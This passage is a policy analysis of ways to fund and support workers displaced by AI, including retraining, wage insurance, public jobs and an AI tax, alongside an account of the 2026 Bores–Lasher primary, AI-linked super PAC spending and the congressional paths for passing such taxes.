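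Programmes that train people for particular jobs in growing industries do much better. Lawrence Katz and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%, mostly by moving people into better-paid kinds of work. The programmes screened applicants carefully, taught skills that local employers had asked for, and helped graduates find jobs. A national programme couldn't screen as strictly, and its organisers would have to know which jobs AI wouldn't replace.

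Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid to retrain workers who lost jobs to imports, probably deserves a better reputation than it has. An official evaluation found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later. But approval depended partly on luck, because some government investigators approved far more petitions than others, and Benjamin Hyman used this variation to estimate the programme's effect. Workers who got in by luck earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who were turned down, though their yearly advantage shrank and was gone by the tenth year.

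Mass displacement would make retraining less effective. In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon and his colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers in each area who got intensive help. Those who got it found work faster, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. If there are 50 vacancies for 100 trained electricians, training another 20 mainly changes who gets hired. Casar compares relying on training alone during mass displacement to offering "swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". The comparison is fair for a collapse in jobs, but not for the present labour market.

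Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, would nevertheless use a tax on AI companies mainly to pay for training, and he doesn't propose a dividend. He released his plan in September 2025, according to Axios' *Mark Kelly* (2025). In *AI for America*, Kelly proposes an AI Horizon Fund that would pay for union apprenticeships, community college courses and partnerships with employers, as well as energy and water infrastructure. Workers who lost their jobs would get more generous unemployment insurance and more time to decide what to do next.

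The fund's money would come from the biggest AI companies. Kelly suggests basing their contributions on how much electricity, water and land they use, on their profits from AI-powered advertising, or on windfall revenue, but he calls the list a starting point and sets no rates. A charge on electricity would raise money even from a company losing billions, while a windfall tax might raise nothing for years.

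Kelly's fund would use mandatory spending, which continues without a new vote each year. This would be worth adding to Bores's plan, because if Congress had to approve the AI Dividend's money annually, a trigger could start payments before Congress had funded them. Kelly would also have the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect data on how people fare after retraining, which would help avoid paying for courses that don't work.

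Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who ran for the U.S. Senate in 2026, focused on people at the start of their careers. NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* describes her proposed AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund, which would create professional apprenticeships in jobs that AI is unlikely to automate. Her plan would also widen unemployment benefits for displaced workers. Hers is probably the best targeted of the plans, because it would help people who have never had a job.

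Accounts differ on how she would pay for it. According to NOTUS, a new tax on large corporations' use of AI would fund the apprenticeships. Transformer reports that companies that "automate away jobs" would pay for the apprenticeships, and that a separate token tax on all companies using AI would support food stamps and Medicaid. The tax NOTUS describes would be much easier to run, because the government wouldn't have to determine which companies had automated which jobs.

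Apprenticeships also depend on employers who want apprentices. A subsidy of $20,000 might persuade an accounting firm to take on a trainee whose routine work AI can already do. But some firms would take the money for people they would have hired anyway, and others would let the apprentice go when the subsidy ended. McMorrow could reduce this waste by paying part of the subsidy only after the apprentice had spent a year in a permanent job.

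Abdul El-Sayed, one of her opponents in the primary, wanted a public fund like Sanders's. He would spend the money differently, on education, job training, unemployment benefits and small-business loans, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*.

A House proposal from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give companies a tax credit for 30% of the cost of training their existing staff in AI, up to $2,500 a year for each employee, according to Osmonbekov. This might help a bookkeeper keep a job that is changing. It would not help someone who has already lost a job, and much of the credit would go to companies that need their staff to learn AI tools anyway.

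### Insuring wages

Wage insurance is for people who find new work at lower pay. The trade programme offered a version to workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than a set limit.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify with workers just too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The economists calculated that the extra taxes and lower jobless benefits covered the programme's cost. A less successful Canadian trial in the 1990s offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly took a full-time job. It raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points.

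This is much closer than a flat dividend to the fire insurance Bores describes, because the payment depends on the loss. A truck driver whose pay fell from $100,000 to $50,000 would get $25,000 a year if the insurance covered half the gap without a cap. If 5 million of the 10 million displaced workers found jobs that paid $20,000 less, covering half their losses would cost $50 billion a year. A 3% tax would pay for most of that if AI revenue were ten times larger.

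Employers might offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up part of the difference. A time limit and a cap on the payment reduce that risk but also leave the driver with less. Wage insurance would work well if AI moved people into worse jobs. Its more serious limitation is that it pays nothing to people who can't find any job, or to graduates who have no old wage to insure.

### Creating public jobs

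Casar wants the government to create jobs if there aren't enough. His model, the Works Progress Administration, employed more than 3 million people at its peak in 1938, when about 10 million Americans were unemployed. The Working Families Party, a progressive party that often backs Democrats, has a similar plan. Julie Gonzales, one of its candidates, says the jobs would be in green infrastructure and health care, but Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) points out that the platform doesn't explain how the programme would work.

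Public jobs cost far more per person than a dividend. Thirty hours a week at $20 an hour comes to about $31,000 a year, and health insurance, materials and supervisors might bring the total to $45,000. At today's AI revenue, the 3% tax would pay for about 87,000 such jobs, or about 870,000 if revenue were ten times larger. Employing all 10 million displaced workers would cost $450 billion a year, nearly four times as much as sending each of them $1,000 a month.

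The government would get something for the extra money, such as child care or repaired bridges. Many people also want to work for reasons other than pay. In an Austrian town that guaranteed jobs to the long-term unemployed, Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes and felt more secure and more valued. However, organising 100 jobs in one town is much easier than organising millions.

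David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes and found that temporary public jobs did little to help people get ordinary jobs later. That is a strong reason not to create such jobs while private employers are hiring, but a much weaker one if those employers no longer need the workers. In that case, care work would be the most sensible place to start, because an ageing country will need more of it and AI can't yet bathe a patient or look after a toddler. But a laid-off programmer may not want care work or be good at it, so Congress would need to offer cash as well.

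## The election campaign and the prospects in Congress

Bores hoped to pursue the AI Dividend in Congress, so his primary was the proposal's first political test. AI-linked groups spent about $27 million on the race, more than two-thirds of it to help him, and he lost by about four points. Very little of the campaign seems to have been about the dividend. Its chances now depend on the Senate's voting rules and on Donald Trump, who remains president until January 2029.

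### Why the industry opposed Bores

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act made Bores a target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost them up to $1 million. The law is about catastrophes, such as AI helping someone engineer a virus, and includes no taxes or payments.

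Newsday reports that Leading the Future, the super PAC that led the campaign against Bores, opposed his original bill but accepted the weaker version that Hochul signed. The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to write it. Defeating Bores would not have repealed a state law that was already enacted, so the campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, likewise says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

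Micah Lasher, the assemblymember who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the industry did not target him. It seems to have targeted Bores because he had led the effort to pass the law and was promising to do the same in Washington, not simply because he had voted for it.

### Leading the Future and its advertisements

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Researcher Molly White's political spending tracker at Citation Needed, *Leading the Future*, shows that the group and its affiliates raised $80.8 million. About $50 million came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Another $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network copies the cryptocurrency industry's, with one super PAC for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican races, American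 Mission.

Think Big ran the attacks on Bores. One early advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Others went after his years at Palantir, whose software the immigration authorities use. Bores says he left over that work. (Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.)

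The dividend can't have provoked the campaign against Bores. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million by 19 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). That was a week after Bores first mentioned a dividend and two months before the memo. WYSU, Newsday and Rogelberg describe the fight over Bores at length without mentioning the dividend, so it probably wasn't prominent later in the campaign either.

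### The groups that backed him

The largest group supporting Bores was Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of a network called Public First. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, told Newsday that it had already raised $30 million from other organisations and objected to the idea that it was simply Anthropic's tool.

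Two smaller super PACs supported only Bores. An Anthropic employee provided most of the early money for Dream NYC, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, put $3.5 million into You Can Push Back. Employees of AI companies also gave directly to his campaign. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI.

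Bores's rivals used this support against him. At a debate in early June, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies backing him, as Fortune (2026) reported. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate and a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

### What the spending totals count

Published figures for the race range from $7.6 million to more than $40 million, mostly because they cover different dates and groups.

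| Spending | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores | $8.2 million | Think Big, whole race |
| For Bores | about $18–19 million | Groups linked to Anthropic, plus You Can Push Back |
| For Lasher | $7.5 million by 3 June | Stand for New York, which received $10 million |
| Against Lasher | more than $3 million by 19 June | Nuestro PAC |

Think Big had spent $7.6 million shortly before the primary, the figure many articles quote, and $8.2 million by the end. The $10 million figure began as a pledge. Bores complained during the campaign that AI donors had promised that much to stop him, and on election night he said they had spent more. Think Big's reported spending against him doesn't support his election-night claim.

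Rogelberg's $27 million combines the AI-linked money on both sides, $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. WYSU's total for "AI and tech groups" is more than $29 million, which exceeds Rogelberg's by about the amount Nuestro PAC spent attacking Lasher. Nuestro PAC says it represents Latino interests, but City & State notes that one of its main donors had recently received a large gift from a fund of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

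The $40 million total, which Gioino repeats, includes money unrelated to AI. Stand for New York PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that all of the PAC's $10 million came from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's former boss. The outside money comes to about $40 million if his whole gift counts, and less if only advertising counts. For example, You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the group had spent $2.9 million by the end of May, but only $1.9 million of that was independent expenditure, the category for advertisements and other direct appeals to voters. Most of the rest went to consultants.

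### The vote and what it shows

Lasher won the 23 June primary with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* reported with 98% of ballot scanners in. Schlossberg took 11%, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7% and the lawyer George Conway 6%. The district is so Democratic that winning the primary usually means winning the seat.

The spending figures give little support to the idea that the AI industry bought Bores's defeat, since his supporters spent more than twice as much as Think Big did. If advertising moved votes in proportion to its cost, AI money would have helped him on balance. According to WYSU, the advertisements mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field. If so, he might have finished further behind if the industry had ignored him. It's also possible that his supporters' spending hurt him, because it gave his rivals their line about Anthropic.

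Lasher had big advantages of his own. According to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, Jerry Nadler, who had represented the area since 1992, endorsed him on 9 February. That was three days before Bores first mentioned a dividend. Hochul also endorsed Lasher, and Rogelberg writes that he was the favourite. These advantages could easily account for four points, as could several other things.

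Polls taken during the race don't settle the question. When the two super PAC networks had spent a combined $2.55 million, each gave Transformer its own survey of the district. Public First's poll showed Bores leading and Leading the Future's did not, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Groups trying to persuade donors have a reason to release only favorable polls.

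The result wasn't a vote against regulating AI. The two candidates who had backed the RAISE Act took almost three-quarters of the vote, and Lasher promised on election night not to take his cues from either company. The result is even weaker evidence of voters' views on the dividend, which few of them may have heard of.

Other races provide little evidence of how AI groups' spending affects elections, because the groups usually back candidates who were likely to win anyway. Citation Needed counts 50 races in which Leading the Future's network spent money, and essentially all of the network's spending against a candidate targeted Bores. His defeat alone is not enough to determine how such attacks affect a candidate's chances.

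The spending may have frightened other politicians even if it didn't decide Bores's race. Leading the Future didn't celebrate his loss, and in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode took this as a sign that Leading the Future knew it hadn't caused the defeat. But the $8.2 million spent on attacks is roughly three times what a typical winning House candidate spends on a whole campaign, and few members would want to attract such spending even if they expected to win.

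So far it hasn't stopped Democrats from proposing taxes on AI. Casar, Foushee and Jacobs introduced their token tax six weeks after the primary. Foushee had some protection, since Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1.6 million supporting her, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Any effect on members who decided not to sponsor such a bill would be very hard to see.

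### What polls say about AI and payments

Americans are uneasy about AI. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Gioino, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate it, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Bores instead puts the share who want more regulation at 80%. In a March NBC News poll cited by Rogelberg, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Neither poll result measures support for taxing AI to fund a dividend.

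In 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans whether they supported a universal basic income to help people who lose their jobs because of advances in AI. 48% said yes and 52% said no, with support at 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. Most supporters wanted companies to fund it through higher taxes, and fewer than half were willing to pay more tax themselves.

In 2020 the Pew Research Center asked about a basic income of around $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, whether or not they work. 45% were in favour and 54% against. The small gap between the two polls isn't good evidence that people prefer a payment linked to AI, because the polls were three years apart and their questions differed in other ways. Both polls predate ChatGPT, so opinion may have moved a good deal since.

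The Gallup result suggests that Bores made his plan harder to sell when he moved from taxing large AI companies to taxing "AI consumption", which sounds like a tax on the respondents themselves. An opponent could quote that phrase in an advertisement.

AI also isn't yet an issue that decides many votes. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, according to Rogelberg, although its importance had risen the most. A member of Congress who backed an AI tax would therefore please many voters only slightly and would displease a few rich donors.

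### How a tax on AI could pass

The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. Taxes are handled there by the Ways and Means Committee and in the Senate by the Finance Committee. A senator can introduce a tax bill, as Sanders and Warner have done, but to pass it the Senate would normally have to attach it to a revenue bill from the House. Bores's plan would probably involve other committees, because it also covers training, labour statistics, share ownership and the oversight of AI.

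Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Neither party has 60 seats, so an ordinary AI tax bill would need support from both. WYSU expects the same rule to force a compromise on AI regulation, which has stalled even though members of both parties say they want it. A new tax is even harder to pass because Republicans have spent the past decade cutting taxes on business investment.

A majority party can avoid the 60-vote rule through budget reconciliation. Both chambers first pass a budget resolution that instructs committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The resulting bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority after at most 20 hours of debate. Bores wants direct payments and changes to business taxes, and Congress has passed both kinds of measure this way. Democrats used reconciliation in March 2021 to send most Americans cheques for $1,400, and Republicans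 used it in July 2025 to restore full expensing, with the vice president breaking a tie.

The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. A provision must change spending or revenue, and that change can't be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage failed this test. A token tax should pass the test, since its main effect is to raise money. Independent oversight of AI models or a duty to report layoffs probably would not, because the budgetary effect would be trivial. Warrants are uncertain because their proceeds would count as money for the government, but rules about who votes the shares or when they must be sold might fail the test.

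Reconciliation also can't change Social Security, so Congress probably couldn't use it to cut the payroll tax that funds the program. That cut is the part of Bores's plan that deals most directly with the cost of hiring people. Congress could instead give employers a credit against their income tax, but a company with no taxable profit would gain nothing unless the credit were refundable.

The hardest limit for the dividend is that a reconciliation bill can't increase deficits after the budget period, which is usually ten years. The Congressional Budget Office generally estimates the cost of a programme that may or may not start as an average across possible futures. Paying 10 million displaced workers $1,000 a month would cost $120 billion a year. If the office saw a 10% chance that the trigger would be met in any given year, it would estimate the cost at $12 billion a year. A 3% tax on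 today's AI revenue would raise only $3.9 billion a year, but if revenue were ten times larger, the same tax would raise $39 billion and easily cover the estimated cost.

A payment of $1,000 a month to every adult would cost an average of $324 billion a year on the same assumption, far more than any token tax proposed in Congress would raise. Legislators could make the programme expire at the end of the budget period, as they often do with tax cuts, but a ten-year programme would be little use as insurance if the displacement came later. The rule would also be an obstacle for Warner's data-centre bill if the bill kept losing revenue after the budget period and nothing else in the same part of the legislation made up the loss.

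### The position after the November elections

In November 2026, voters elected the Congress that meets on 3 January 2027, but Trump remains president. A party with narrow majorities in both chambers could pass an AI tax through reconciliation, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Reconciliation can't start unless both chambers agree on a budget resolution.

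Bills that have not become law by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. None of the proposals to tax AI has become law.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of big AI companies' stock for a public fund | Sanders (independent) | Introduced 18 June |
| End to expensing for AI data centres | Warner (Democrat) | Introduced in July |
| Tax on tokens and AI revenue | Casar, Foushee and Jacobs (Democrats) | Introduced 6 August |
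| Tax on data centres' electricity | Salinas (Democrat) | Introduced in August |
| Tax on data centres' receipts | Wyden (Democrat) | Draft released in October |
| Excise tax on AI companies' revenue | Schatz (Democrat) | Draft |

Every sponsor is a Democrat except Sanders, an independent who votes with them. The bills are therefore very unlikely to pass before 2029, and introducing them is mainly useful as preparation. The sponsors can find gaps in the definitions, get official revenue estimates and build support among colleagues. Wyden, as the Finance Committee's senior Democrat, would also be well placed to write the tax section of a future reconciliation bill.

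Some parts of Bores's plan could advance sooner. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve data on job displacement, has sponsors from both parties and imposes no tax. The credit for training workers to use AI also has a sponsor from each party. Trump has said he wants public stakes in AI companies, and he could make a deal with companies that agreed to give up shares, but he has shown no interest in tying the proceeds to job losses.

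Delay matters more for the warrants than for the taxes. In the earlier example, warrants with a strike price of $3,000 earn the government $143 billion if the shares rise from $1,000 to $6,000. If Congress waits until the shares have tripled to $3,000 and again sets the strike price at three times the current price, the strike price will be $9,000, and the warrants will pay nothing when the shares reach $6,000. Congress could choose a lower strike price, but the companies would be giving up something far more valuable and would fight much harder.

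A sudden rise in unemployment could change these calculations. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0 in March 2020, approving large household payments that would have had no chance a month earlier. Republicans might well vote for emergency cheques again. But Congress would probably borrow the money, and an emergency bill is unlikely to include a carefully designed token tax.

### How the AI companies might lobby

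The two super PAC networks were fighting over regulation, and they may not divide the same way over a tax. Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation", so it would almost certainly fight a token tax. Public First was set up to support safety rules, and its spending for Bores and Foushee isn't evidence that it would spend to help Congress tax its largest known corporate donor.

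At Anthropic's current sales, a 3% tax on revenue would come to about $2.4 billion a year, roughly 120 times its gift to Public First Action. Amodei has said he would accept a tax of about that size. His statement has some value, but speaking in favour of a tax is much easier than lobbying for one, and the company would probably want to influence how the law defined revenue.

Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, still had $31.5 million after the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). AI companies will also keep lobbying between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to WYSU. Supporters of an AI tax have nothing comparable, although labour unions could help them organise if they decided that the revenue would reach their members.

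A mild tax may be easier to pass than its supporters expect, because the companies have more to fear from other proposals. An executive choosing between a 3% tax and Sanders's demand for half the company's stock would take the tax. The same comparison makes Bores's warrants more acceptable to companies. But the comparison only matters if companies believe Congress might pass Sanders's bill, and at present they have little reason to.

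### Who Decides

Bores has moved from writing policy to helping others write it. On 15 September 2026 he and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that had already raised $10 million. It hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027, in time for the 2028 elections. Bores told Gioino that he isn't trying to match Leading the Future's spending. Who Decides works in 11 battleground states, through organisations already active there.

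He wants these organisations to agree on "a shared floor" of AI measures they all support, and says he will help them develop their own agendas instead of handing them one. On that description, Who Decides would promote the dividend only if its partners chose to. Some might prefer Casar's public jobs or Sanders's fund, and groups that work on child safety or data centres may not want to take a position on taxes.

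This is a sensible way to build a coalition. Bores says 55 organisations helped to pass the RAISE Act, and they presumably didn't agree about much else. But a shared floor tends to leave out the most contested proposals, and a new tax that pays for a new benefit is among the most contested in domestic policy. The dividend may do better with individual politicians. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his defeat, along with 16 members of Congress in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, all of them Democrats.

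A presidential candidate could give the plan a large audience and a reason to settle its details, which neither the nonprofit nor the House bills can do. Primary rivals would ask what the payment is, who gets it and how much tax it requires. Bores ran for Congress without answering those questions, partly because his opponents were arguing about who was paying for his advertisements.
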